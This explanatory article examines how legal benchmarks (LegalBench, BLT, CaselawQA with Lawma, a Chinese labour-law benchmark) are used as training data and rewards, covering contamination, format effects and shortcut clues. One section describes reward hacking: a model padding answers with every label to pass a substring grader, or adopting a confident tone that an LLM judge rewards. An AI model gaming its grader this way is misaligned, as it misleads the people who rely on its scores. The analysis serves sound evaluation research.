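# Using evaluation benchmarks as training signals for legal language models

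## Legal benchmarks, post-training, and what training on a test means

A legal benchmark is a fixed set of legal tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers, researchers and law firms use these benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, on jobs such as sorting contract clauses or applying a statute to a set of facts. Developers also use them to train models. Some train a model to imitate a benchmark's questions and answers. Others use the scoring rule during training to grade the model's own attempts, and reinforce the ones that score well. Both are forms of post-training, which is all training after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing.

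"Training on a test" covers several different practices. Some of them teach law to a model, but sometimes a model trained on a test does well only on that test.

### LegalBench and one of its items

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks with data from 36 sources, some of it handmade by lawyers and legal scholars. Earlier legal benchmarks mostly came with large training sets, and researchers trained a specialised model on one part of the data and tested it on the rest. Guha and colleagues designed theirs for newer models that can attempt an unfamiliar task from an instruction and a few examples in the prompt, so they could leave out the large training sets and put more effort into adding tasks. The smallest tasks have about 50 items, and the average is 563.

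The tasks cover six types of legal reasoning. In issue-spotting, a model decides whether a set of facts raises a given legal question, such as whether a post on a legal advice forum concerns public benefits. In rule-recall, it states the law itself, such as the four requirements for certifying a class action. In rule-conclusion, it is given the rule and must state the outcome. Rule-application uses the same cases, but the model must also explain the outcome. In interpretation, it reads a legal text, for instance to decide whether a clause lets one party audit the other's books. In rhetorical-understanding, it identifies the function of a passage of legal argument, such as defining a term. Nearly three quarters of the tasks are interpretation, and 112 of the 162 have only two possible answers.

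A small task on trademarks shows how the scoring works. In American law, a name qualifies for trademark protection only if it is distinctive, and courts sort names into five categories from a 1976 case, *Abercrombie & Fitch v. Hunting World*. "Salt" for packaged sodium chloride is generic, "Sharp" for a television is descriptive, and "Greyhound" for a bus service is suggestive. "Apple" for a software company is arbitrary, meaning a real word with no link to the product. A made-up word is fanciful. One item in the task gives the mark "Imprion" for a line of sports drinks, and the right answer is "fanciful".

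Guha and colleagues wrote about a hundred of these. They set aside five, one per category, as examples for prompts, and kept 95 for testing. A program checks whether the model's output matches the label exactly. If the label is "Fanciful", the program accepts that word but rejects "A coined term, so about as strong as a mark can be", even though a trademark lawyer would accept either answer. The program calculates accuracy for each category and averages the five results, so a model gains nothing by always guessing the most common label.

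Guha and colleagues say that anyone with basic training in intellectual property finds this task easy, and they doubt that lawyers will ever use a model for it in practice. They included it to measure reasoning. Even a genuine improvement on the task is therefore limited evidence that a model has become better at legal work.

In 2023 the best model tested, GPT-4, had average scores ranging from 59.2% on rule-recall to 89.9% on rule-conclusion. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56% as of October 1, 2026, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the top score a margin of 0.33 points either way, so the order of these three may be chance. The first 27 models are within four points of each other, but this clustering is weak evidence of whether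 models can now do a lawyer's job. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which requires a model to complete legal work from a set of files, the best score on November 19 was 27.08%.

### Three ways to post-train a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. The developer supplies a prompt $x$ and a desired answer made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to lower the loss

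$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

SFT makes each token of the example answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Theory of Deep Learning*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, describes SFT as the step that teaches a model the format of a helpful assistant. According to the notes, a fairly small number of varied examples is enough for the model to start applying what it learned earlier to new situations. So a jump in score after SFT may come from knowledge the model already had.

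Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For the sports drink, the better answer might explain that "Imprion" has no dictionary meaning, while the worse one only asserts the category. The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each answer, DPO divides the probability the model now gives that answer by the probability it gave before tuning. Training then increases this ratio for the better answer relative to the worse one. An older method first uses the pairs to train a separate reward model that can score any answer, then uses those scores to train the main model. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Kuwata et al., 2026) credits DPO with making training simpler and more stable by removing the need for a reward model.

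Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the model generates answers to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to update the model's weights. The scores can instead come from a program, such as LegalBench's exact-match check, or from an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer meets a stated criterion. Benchmarks are attractive for training largely because someone has already written the tasks and worked out how to score them.

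Several of the legal models trained this way use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and each answer receives a reward $R_i$. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set it out, the method then computes an "advantage" for every answer:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that average. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

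Suppose a model answers the "Imprion" item eight times and gives the right answer, "fanciful", twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Each right answer is therefore reinforced more strongly than each wrong one is discouraged, but the eight advantages sum to zero. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

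If a model gets an item right with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is unanimous, and so provides no training signal, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At 95% accuracy with eight answers per group, about two thirds of groups are unanimous. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Good models therefore have little to gain from training by this method on a benchmark they have nearly mastered, though it may still be useful as a test.

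### What training and test can share

Training data and a test can share items, a kind of task, an answer format or a grader. Each kind of overlap can raise a score on the trademark task for a different reason.

If the training data contain the "Imprion" question with its answer, the model can recall the answer. AI researchers call this contamination. A higher score that comes from it is not a gain in legal ability, because the same model might fail on the next invented word. Contamination is the extreme case of overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of one sample of items instead of a pattern that holds beyond it. It is also hard to rule out. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier findings that filters that search for matching text miss paraphrased test items, so deleting exact copies from the training data is not enough. More careful checks also compare meaning. *Scaling Agentic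 Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact text, by near-duplicates and by a judgement of what the tasks require.

LegalBench is easy to train on because its task data, prompts and scoring code are all public, and its *Getting started* directs visitors to them. Guha and colleagues warned in 2023 that some tasks might have leaked into the training data of commercial models. For a task on predicting case citations, they took sentences only from court opinions published after January 1, 2023, because most models at the time had not been trained on text from that year. The cutoff stopped protecting the task once developers trained on newer text.

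Test items can influence a model even when nobody trains on them. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated querying of the same test set as a separate way for test information to get into a model. Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a model that would each get 80% of trademark questions right in the long run. On a 95-item test, their scores will scatter by about four points through chance alone. If the errors are independent, the best of the twenty should score around 88%. A developer who keeps that version and reports its score has overfitted to the test by selection.

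A developer could train a model on a thousand new trademark questions, none of them in LegalBench. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task and says it is not malpractice. Such training can teach a model some law. In 2023, the model Claude-1 classified "Trim" as a suggestive mark for nail clippers, although the word describes what the clippers do. A model that learns from new examples to tell descriptive marks from suggestive ones has learned a narrow piece of trademark law. Its trademark score cannot show whether it also reads contracts better, which would be transfer, meaning improvement on work it was not trained for.

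This kind of training does distort comparisons between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of computing power in initial training, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of their apparent progress had come from more practice at those kinds of questions. The researchers propose giving all models the same practice before comparing them. The study did not cover law, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

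The new examples can also be too close to the test or too far from it. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks that deliberately pairs training tasks with held-out ones (tasks kept back for testing only), warns that a model may improve merely by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure the test requires. It also warns that when the training and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement shows nothing about the model's ability to learn.

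Training can improve a model's score on a legal benchmark by teaching it the answer format, without teaching it any law. If a model knows that "Imprion" is an invented word but replies with a paragraph, training it on a few hundred one-word answers on any subject will raise its trademark score. These formatting effects can be large. In the 2023 tests, a small model, Vicuna-7B, averaged 3.9% on issue-spotting, where most questions are yes-or-no and random guessing would get about half right. Guha and colleagues attribute the Vicuna models' low scores to malformed output, such as blank spaces and random characters. For Claude, they had to add an instruction listing the permitted labels because they otherwise struggled to extract an answer from the text.

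Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues isolated the effect. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead over older ones when scoring was based on which answer the model rated the most likely continuation of the question. The researchers then rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, listing four options and telling the model to pick one, and newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that lead, since the questions had not changed. Skill with a format has some value to a law firm that needs output in a fixed form, but it should not count as better legal reasoning.

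The exact-match grader is hard to trick on the trademark task, because only one of the five labels is correct. If it only checked whether the correct label appeared somewhere in the answer, a model could list all five every time and score 100%. LegalBench uses a similar check in its open-ended citation task, where an answer passes if it contains the name of the correct case, with no penalty for naming other cases as well. This check is probably fine for testing models that have no incentive to exploit it. Used as a reward, it encourages padding, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Raising the reward without improving the work is called reward hacking.

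An LLM judge is easier to exploit. Suppose the model must explain why "Imprion" is fanciful and a judge marks the explanation. Training against that judge may teach the model to find the right reasons, or just to adopt a confident tone that the judge happens to reward. If the same judge then grades the final test, the score goes up in both cases. A different grader, ideally a lawyer, could tell which of the two the model learned.

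Most real training shares more than one feature with the test. If a developer writes new trademark questions in LegalBench's style and rewards exact matches, the training shares the test's task, format and grader, and it will be hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed to the resulting gain.

### Why the two uses pull apart

Keeping a test secret helps prevent contamination. The test also has to stay stable so that a score from 2026 can be compared with one from 2023. It does not have to be very big, since a thousand items are enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points, as long as each item has an answer that experts would not dispute. LegalBench leaves out questions on which lawyers could reasonably disagree.

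Training has almost the opposite requirements. It needs many items, because a model that sees the same 95 trademarks repeatedly will start to memorise them, and the model has to see the items to train on them. Unlike ordinary testing, training also needs a grader that can withstand thousands of attempts, because the model is reinforced for every loophole it finds.

Training also benefits from partial credit. Suppose a model writes eight drafts of a legal memo, and the grader uses a rubric, a list of 50 pass-or-fail criteria written for that task. Each draft meets between 30 and 42 of them. A partner at a law firm might care only whether a memo meets all 50, since one missed deadline can lose a case. By that standard all eight drafts score zero, and GRPO learns nothing. If the reward is instead the share of criteria met, the scores range from 0.60 to 0.84, and GRPO can learn from the differences.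 Many rubrics for legal work already exist. Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, released a benchmark in 2026 with more than 1,200 tasks and over 75,000 rubric criteria. The drawback of partial credit is that a judge, usually an LLM, has to rule on every criterion, and each ruling is another chance for a model to get credit it doesn't deserve.

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A model's score on a trademark benchmark, for example, depends partly on trademark reasoning and partly on other factors, such as whether the model spells the label correctly or has seen the item before. These other factors add some noise when people use the score only to compare models. Training a model to raise the score rewards them along with the reasoning, and whichever is easiest to improve may well improve first.

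According to LegalBench's *Task organization*, each task's training split holds only a handful of labelled items, meant as examples for prompts, and users are welcome to divide the items differently to get larger training sets. A developer who does so can no longer compare the result with scores on the original split, and anyone reading the new score needs to know which items were used for training and which for testing.

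## BLT and Lawma: fine-tuning on a benchmark's own training questions

LegalBench has only a handful of labelled training items per task. Some other legal benchmarks include thousands, made in the same way as the test questions, and their creators have trained models on them and published the scores from before and after training. Two of these benchmarks, BLT and CaselawQA, are useful to compare because BLT tests skills too basic to be useful to a lawyer on their own, while CaselawQA consists of work that legal researchers hire people to do.

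### BLT: finding a line in a transcript

*BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023), short for Basic Legal Text, tested whether language models can look things up in legal documents as reliably as a paralegal. The benchmark uses deposition transcripts, the U.S. Code and invented statutes. Deposition transcripts record a witness's testimony under oath, with numbered lines that lawyers cite in court filings. The U.S. Code is the official compilation of federal statutes. A program writes the invented statutes out of nonsense words so that no model can have seen them before.

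There are eleven tasks. For each kind of document, a model either finds the citation for some quoted words or supplies the words at a given citation. For real and invented statutes, it also matches defined terms to the subsections that define them. The last task changes a detail in a real statute, such as a number, and tests whether the model returns the new wording or the old wording it memorized.

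These tasks were harder for 2023 models than they look. One short invented statute, section 5217, defines "baitisolist" in subsection (b) and "roussiont" in subsection (c). When the researchers asked GPT-4 for the citation that defines "roussiont", it answered "section 5217(b)".

On the version of BLT with the shortest documents, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 66%, but only 32% when it had to quote a given line of a transcript. GPT-4 averaged 92.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% in a later round of tests, but Anthropic trained it after the BLT questions went online, so its training data may have included them. These models are all outdated now, and their scores matter here mainly as a baseline for a training experiment.

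The program that produced 100 test questions for each task also produced 1,000 training questions per task. Blair-Stanek and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo with two passes over 9,900 of these 11,000 training questions. The model then scored between 98% and 100% on every task, averaging 99.7%.

The model is unlikely to have scored this well by recalling test items, at least on the invented statutes and the transcripts, which the researchers had renumbered. But training used the same tasks, format and grader as the test, so the 99.7% score is good evidence only that the model can do these eleven tasks on documents of this length.

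Part of GPT-3.5-turbo's gain may also have come from ability it already had. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to find a line in a transcript, it got 82% right with the question after the transcript and 99% with the question before it. Putting the question first lowered GPT-4's score on seven of the eleven tasks, so it doesn't help in general, but GPT-4 could clearly find transcript lines much better than it did with the question last. Fine-tuning on thousands of questions in one fixed layout can teach a model to cope with that layout. Nobody ran this check on GPT-3.5-turbo, so we don't know how much of its gain came from this.

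Document length is another limit. The shortest version of BLT uses one or two pages of transcript, whereas a real deposition often runs to more than 100. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4-turbo scored 86% on the shortest version and 20% on the longest, which uses transcripts of 120 or 140 pages. The model that Blair-Stanek and colleagues trained could process only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so they could not test whether it would be as close to perfect on documents of realistic length.

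### The gain on tax-law cases

The researchers ran one test outside BLT, using SARA, which is also one of the sources of LegalBench. In SARA, a model must apply sections of the federal tax code to short sets of facts. In one case, Alice and Bob marry in 1992 and Alice dies in July 2014. The question is whether section 2(b)(2)(C) applies to Bob in 2014. The answer is yes, because under that provision a person counts as married at the end of a tax year if their spouse died during it.

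It is reasonable to expect some transfer, because a model has to find the subsection that a SARA question cites in order to answer it. The same researchers had earlier seen GPT-3 fail because it applied the text of a neighbouring subsection. GPT-3.5-turbo got 150 of 276 SARA cases right (54.3%) before fine-tuning and 168 (60.9%) afterwards.

This is a small difference for a test of this size. If the two scores came from independent samples, with an average accuracy of 0.576, the gap would be

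$$z = \frac{18/276}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.576 \times 0.424 / 276}} \approx 1.55$$

standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in eight.

The samples were not independent, though, because both versions of the model answered the same 276 questions. The right calculation depends on how many answers changed. Suppose fine-tuning corrected $b$ wrong answers and spoiled $c$ right ones. The net gain is $b - c = 18$, and the standard test for paired answers, McNemar's test, gives

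$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{18}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

If fine-tuning corrected 30 answers and spoiled 12, $z$ is about 2.8 and the improvement is very probably real. If it corrected 76 and spoiled 58, $z$ is back to 1.55. The result passes the usual 5% threshold only if no more than 84 answers were corrected or spoiled in total. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published the two totals and no significance test, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether the improvement is statistically significant.

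Even if the improvement is real, it may not be an improvement in legal reasoning. In the case of Alice and Bob, the original model digressed into the definition of a surviving spouse and then said it could not reach a conclusion, which the researchers counted as wrong. The fine-tuned model gave a direct, correct answer. BLT's training answers are short and definite, so they may well have taught the model to give definite answers. If the original model had declined to answer 36 of the 276 cases, and the fine-tuned model had simply guessed on those, guessing would have produced about 18 more correct answers, which is the whole gain.

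Blair-Stanek and colleagues report no control experiment that could separate these explanations. They could have trained a second copy of GPT-3.5-turbo on 9,900 lookup questions with equally short answers about non-legal material, such as recipes and railway timetables. If its SARA score had risen just as much, the legal content of BLT would have contributed nothing. Without that control, the SARA result is weak evidence of transfer, although the direction is plausible. Their claim that it shows BLT's training data help with higher-level legal tasks is too strong. The fine-tuned model also still got about four in ten yes-or-no questions wrong.

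### Lawma: coding court opinions

Scholars who study courts statistically need to turn thousands of written opinions into data on what each case was about, whether the court reversed the lower court's decision, and whether the outcome was liberal or conservative. Usually a research assistant reads each opinion and picks a code from a list, at perhaps a few dozen an hour.

*Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) turned two large databases of such codes into a benchmark called CaselawQA. One database covers the U.S. Supreme Court from 1946 onward, and the other the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. Each variable became a multiple-choice task, 260 in all, with the human coders' entries as the correct answers. A model reads the court's opinion, a description of the variable and a list of options. In one task, the model must decide whether the Supreme Court overruled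 one of its own precedents. Under the task's instructions, merely "distinguishing" a precedent does not count.

The researchers matched 24,916 cases to the text of their opinions and divided them by case: 70% for training, 10% for checking progress during training, and 20% for testing. One opinion can supply dozens of questions with related answers, so dividing by case prevents a model from benefiting on the test from having seen the same case in training. The full set has nearly 719,000 questions, and the main test uses 10,000 of them.

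They then fine-tuned five small models, with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters, on all 260 tasks at once. The largest, Lawma 8B, scored 87%. A Llama model of the same size without this training scored 59%, and always choosing the most common answer would have scored 40%. The best commercial model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 78%, and GPT-4.5 scored 76%. Even the 135-million-parameter model reached 77%.

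Those commercial models date from early 2025 or before, so Lawma's nine-point lead over them is also dated and doesn't show whether it would beat the models of late 2026. Its 28-point gain over a model of the same size without this training is more lasting evidence, because it doesn't depend on how good competing models were at the time. In the same study, training on legal text in general helped much less. SaulLM 54B, which its developers had trained on large amounts of legal text, scored 47%, against 43% for the model they started from.

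Fine-tuning required only modest amounts of data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues picked ten tasks of particular interest to legal scholars and trained separate models on 10, 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 examples of each, repeating every setting with five random samples. On seven of the ten tasks, hundreds of examples were enough to match or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The number of examples needed to match Claude is approximate, because the researchers ran it on only 100 questions per task to save money. A score of 75% on 100 questions has a margin of error of more than eight points either way. This imprecision does not change the practical conclusion that a scholar can label enough cases by hand.

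The gains varied by task. In one task, a model classifies a lower court's decision as liberal or conservative based on the Supreme Court's opinion in the case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than always giving the most common answer, and Lawma 8B beat it by 30 points. Part of this gap probably comes from knowing the labelling conventions. The people who label the cases need rules for what counts as liberal in a tax dispute or a dispute between two companies, and a model can learn how they applied those rules from hundreds of labelled cases.

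Training on many tasks also seems to have helped with individual tasks. On seven of the ten tasks, a model trained for one pass over the data for all 260 tasks did better than a model trained on that task alone. Training Lawma 8B further on a single task gave small improvements on only three of the ten. So some of what the model learned from one task was useful for others, at least within the benchmark.

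The researchers also tested whether training on one court's tasks improves accuracy on another's. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters only on the appeals court tasks and measured its accuracy on the Supreme Court tasks during training. The gain in Supreme Court accuracy peaked at 18.8 points a fifth of the way through training. By the end it had shrunk to 11.3 points, even though accuracy on the appeals court tasks kept improving.

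This is better evidence of transfer than BLT's because the effect is larger, but the 18.8 points are the peak of a curve, and the researchers could locate that peak only because they had Supreme Court labels to test against. A scholar with no labels for the new court would not know when to stop training and might end up nearer 11.3. The two sets of tasks also share a prompt format and many concepts, such as the issue area of a case and the court where it began, so some of the early gain may have come from learning how to answer this kind of question. The model trained only on appeals cases ended with 51.6% on the Supreme Court tasks, while Lawma 8B, which had trained on both courts, had 82.4%.

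Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not run Lawma on LegalBench, because they had specialised it for these two databases. They say their results may not hold for other areas of law or other countries. The experiments therefore show transfer between related coding tasks, but not whether it extends to contracts, advice or drafting.

### When the benchmark task is the job

If the test task is the work that someone wants done, training on it seems entirely legitimate. Suppose a scholar wants to know how often appeals courts reversed the decisions they reviewed, and has 20,000 opinions to code. The scholar labels a random sample of 600, trains a model on 400 of them and tests it on the other 200. The model's error rate on those 200 is an estimate of its error rate on the remaining 19,400. The model doesn't need to understand law more broadly for this purpose.

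This argument is right, but it applies less widely than one might infer from the Lawma scores. It holds only when the test cases resemble the ones that still need coding. CaselawQA divides its cases at random, so a test opinion from 1975 has counterparts from the same court and period in the training set. The scholar with 20,000 uncoded opinions from a single archive is in the same position. Someone who wants to code decisions from 2026 would need to label a fresh sample, because the appeals database stops in 1988 and courts have since changed what they hear and how they write.

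Human performance is another standard for judging Lawma 8B. For some variables in the appeals court database, two people coded the same cases independently. They agreed on the general issue of the case 97.6% of the time, while Lawma 8B matched the database 93.2% of the time, after an adjustment that makes the two figures comparable. On the main variable for ideological direction, the coders agreed 94% of the time and the model matched the database 80.5% of the time. The coders always agreed on which circuit had decided the case, which is a factual question, but the model got it wrong about 7% of the time. The model could therefore nearly replace a scholar's research assistant on some tasks but should not on others, a difference that the overall score of 87% hides.

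Researchers also need to know which cases the model gets wrong. Errors on ideology that fell evenly on both sides would mostly add noise, but if the model tended to label conservative decisions as liberal, a study of judges' politics would be biased, and the model's accuracy figure would not show it. A scholar can check for this by comparing the model's labels with the human labels in the test sample.

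The same argument does not work for BLT. Blair-Stanek and colleagues say that lawyers would not ask a model to do these tasks in isolation, and that they chose them as prerequisites for harder work, such as drafting a filing that cites the right lines of a transcript. If a person can find any line in a transcript, we can usually assume that they can also read it. That inference was already unreliable for language models, and it gets weaker once a model has been trained on thousands of lookup questions. After that training, the score is still a good measure of lookup but a worse indicator of other abilities.

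### Giving every model the same practice

The comparison between Lawma 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is fair for a scholar choosing a tool, but not as a ranking of how well the two models read court opinions, because only Lawma had been fine-tuned on the tasks. *Training on the Test Task* addressed this problem by giving every model the same fine-tuning before comparing them, which nearly eliminated the lead of newer models over older ones.

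To measure the lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted an equation to the scores of all 56 models:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used for its initial training, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Models do no better than guessing below the threshold $c_e$, and above it accuracy rises with $\log C$ at the rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The quantity of interest is $\theta$, the advantage of newer models after accounting for computing power.

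The researchers also created a gap on purpose, because a shrinking $\theta$ does not prove that practice caused the original one. Using only older models, they fine-tuned copies on the task data. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. The researchers then gave both groups further practice on the task data, and the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test. Because the groups had differed only in practice, this shows that the method nearly removes a gap that practice caused.

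A further experiment makes it less likely, at least on MMLU, that heavy practice covered up real differences in knowledge, as cramming can for students. The researchers rescored MMLU by likeliest continuation, as they had with ARC and HellaSwag, instead of multiple choice. With no extra training, the newer models' lead dropped from about 7 points to less than 1, so they had mostly become better at multiple choice.

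The remedy can change which model looks best. Before the extra practice, the Qwen 1.5 models were well ahead of Llama 2 on both tests, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally for the same computing power. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rankings are only of historical interest, but any leaderboard that mixes models with different amounts of practice has the same problem.

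The main drawback is the amount of data required. For each test, the researchers trained every model for three passes over at least about 100,000 practice questions, far more than could be set aside from LegalBench. CaselawQA is one of the few legal benchmarks with a large enough training set. However, the practice questions do not have to closely resemble the test. The ones for MMLU came from other multiple-choice tests, and training on them also removed the newer models' lead on multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag. One pool of legal practice questions might therefore work for several legal benchmarks, though the researchers did not try this.

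Access is a harder problem. Fine-tuning requires either a model's weights or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service, and most users of commercial models can only send prompts. This rules out fine-tuning for many of the models that law firms would most like to compare. The computing costs are small compared with those of initial training, but they recur for every model tested.

Equal practice also makes the score an estimate of what a model could do after specialised training, which suits a scholar who plans to fine-tune one. The ordinary score is more useful to a law firm that will use a model as it comes, since a model that already knows the format will save the firm trouble. The five Lawma models give an idea of how models compare after equal practice. From smallest to largest, they scored 77%, 82%, 85%, 86% and 87%. Larger models did better, but the largest scored only ten points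 higher than the smallest, despite being about 60 times larger.

### Shortcuts in the questions

Training on a benchmark's questions can teach a model to answer from clues that have little to do with law. The crudest clue is how often each answer occurs. In the appeals court database, nearly every case has the same value for a variable called COMMENT. The Lawma paper limits the most common answer to half of the questions in each task, which for COMMENT meant discarding all but 0.13% of the cases with that answer. This implies that in the full database, a program that always gave the most common answer would be right 99.9% of the time.

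The same arithmetic changes the meaning of one of their results. Two human coders agreed only 76% of the time on a variable called WEIGHTEV, and Lawma 8B had an adjusted accuracy of 78.7%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the model as surprisingly close to the coders here. To balance this task, they kept 28.72% of the cases with the most common answer, so that answer must make up

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.2872} \approx 77.7\%$$

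of the full database. A program that had never read an opinion would come within about a point of Lawma. The model did learn something, since it scored 77.2% on the balanced version, where the same program would get 50%. But being close to the human agreement rate is not much of an achievement on this variable.

Balancing the answers does not remove clues in the wording. In LegalBench's trademark task, a spell-checker that labelled every unknown word "fanciful" would get "Imprion" right without using any knowledge of trademarks. The invented statute in BLT introduces each definition with the same formula, 'The term "roussiont" means', so a model can find the right subsection by looking for that phrase. Real contracts may instead define a term in brackets halfway through a sentence, or refer the reader to a schedule. Training on a thousand BLT-style questions does not reward a model for learning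 to handle these variations.

Testing on fresh questions prevents a model from recalling answers, but not from using a clue that runs through the training questions, because the test questions will usually contain it too. One way to detect such clues is to train a very simple program on word counts alone and measure how far it beats guessing. Another is to rewrite the test questions so that the clue points to the wrong answer. A model that has learned the law should score nearly as well on the rewritten questions.

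### A labour-law model from 2026

A newer paper, *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), shows several of these problems together. The researchers created twelve tasks on Chinese labour law, ranging from reciting statutes to analysing a dispute. They also wrote 51,236 training examples in the same formats and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters. The resulting model, LaborLawLLM, averaged 0.68 out of 1 on the benchmark. The original model averaged 0.51, and the best general models in the comparison, including DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.61.

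The scores for individual tasks do not support Lan and colleagues' claim that the result comes from broad improvements in understanding labour law. In the table, the first group of tasks consists of reciting statutes, answering exam questions, classifying cases and compensation, and extracting the names of the parties. The second consists of summarising claims and disputed issues, finding the statutes that apply, and analysing cases.

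| Average score | Qwen2.5-7B | LaborLawLLM | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation, exams, classification, names | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Claims, issues, applicable statutes, analysis | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| All twelve tasks | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The entire gain comes from the first group of tasks. In the second group, which is closer to a labour lawyer's work, the average score barely changed after eight passes through the training data. Some tasks improved, such as predicting which statutes a court cited (from 0.29 to 0.43), while scores fell for summarising a plaintiff's claims (from 0.46 to 0.36) and identifying the disputed issues (from 0.64 to 0.57). Lan and colleagues do not name either of the last two tasks when they list the skills their training data cover, so the model may have lost some general ability as it specialised. An LLM judge scored both tasks, and a change in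 style could account for part of the drop.

The score for finding the statute that fits a made-up scenario also fell, from 0.22 to 0.11. The researchers attribute this to format, since the model gives brief citations while the metric, which measures overlap with a reference text, rewards longer answers. That may be so, but the task's instructions call for the full text of the provision, so a model that gives only the citation has not followed them.

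The most striking result is on exam questions with one right answer, where the score rose from 0.70 to 1.00. DeepSeek-V3 got 84% of these questions right. Learning the answer format cannot explain much of the gain, because the scoring program also accepts a letter that it finds in ordinary prose. The questions come from public national exams, and the training data also contain exam-style questions. It seems likelier that some of the test questions, or close variants of them, were in the training data than that a 7-billion-parameter model learned enough labour law to answer every question.

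Lan and colleagues say they used the benchmark questions only for evaluation, but they don't describe a check for overlap or a split by court case like CaselawQA's. Most of the benchmark's tasks draw on court judgments from Jiangsu province, and one judgment can supply a category, a list of compensation items, the names of the parties and the statutes cited. The same judgment could therefore appear in the training data for one task and the test data for another.

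The high classification scores may still have practical value. LaborLawLLM assigned 99% of disputes to the correct one of twelve categories, up from 65%. A court registry could use the model to sort incoming cases, provided it is as accurate on judgments outside its training data. To test for wider legal ability, the natural next step would be to run Qwen2.5-7B and LaborLawLLM on a benchmark of Chinese law that Lan and colleagues did not build, such as LawBench or LexEval. They cite both but report no results on either.

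## LABPO and related models: using a benchmark's metrics as the reward

A criminal judgment ends with items that a program can check: a charge, the statute articles it is based on, a prison term and often a fine. Several benchmarks of Chinese law score a model's predictions of these items against the court's decision, and since 2025 researchers have used the same kinds of score as rewards. BLT and Lawma trained models to reproduce correct answers. Training with these rewards instead reinforces whichever of a model's own answers come closest to the court's.

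### From a judgment to a reward

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a man who sold gasoline without a licence in the summer of 2016. He bought the fuel and his partners sold it to drivers from a truck, taking in 83,523 yuan. He turned himself in the following June and pleaded guilty. The court convicted him of illegal business operations, sentenced him to eight months in prison with one year of probation, and fined him 20,000 yuan.

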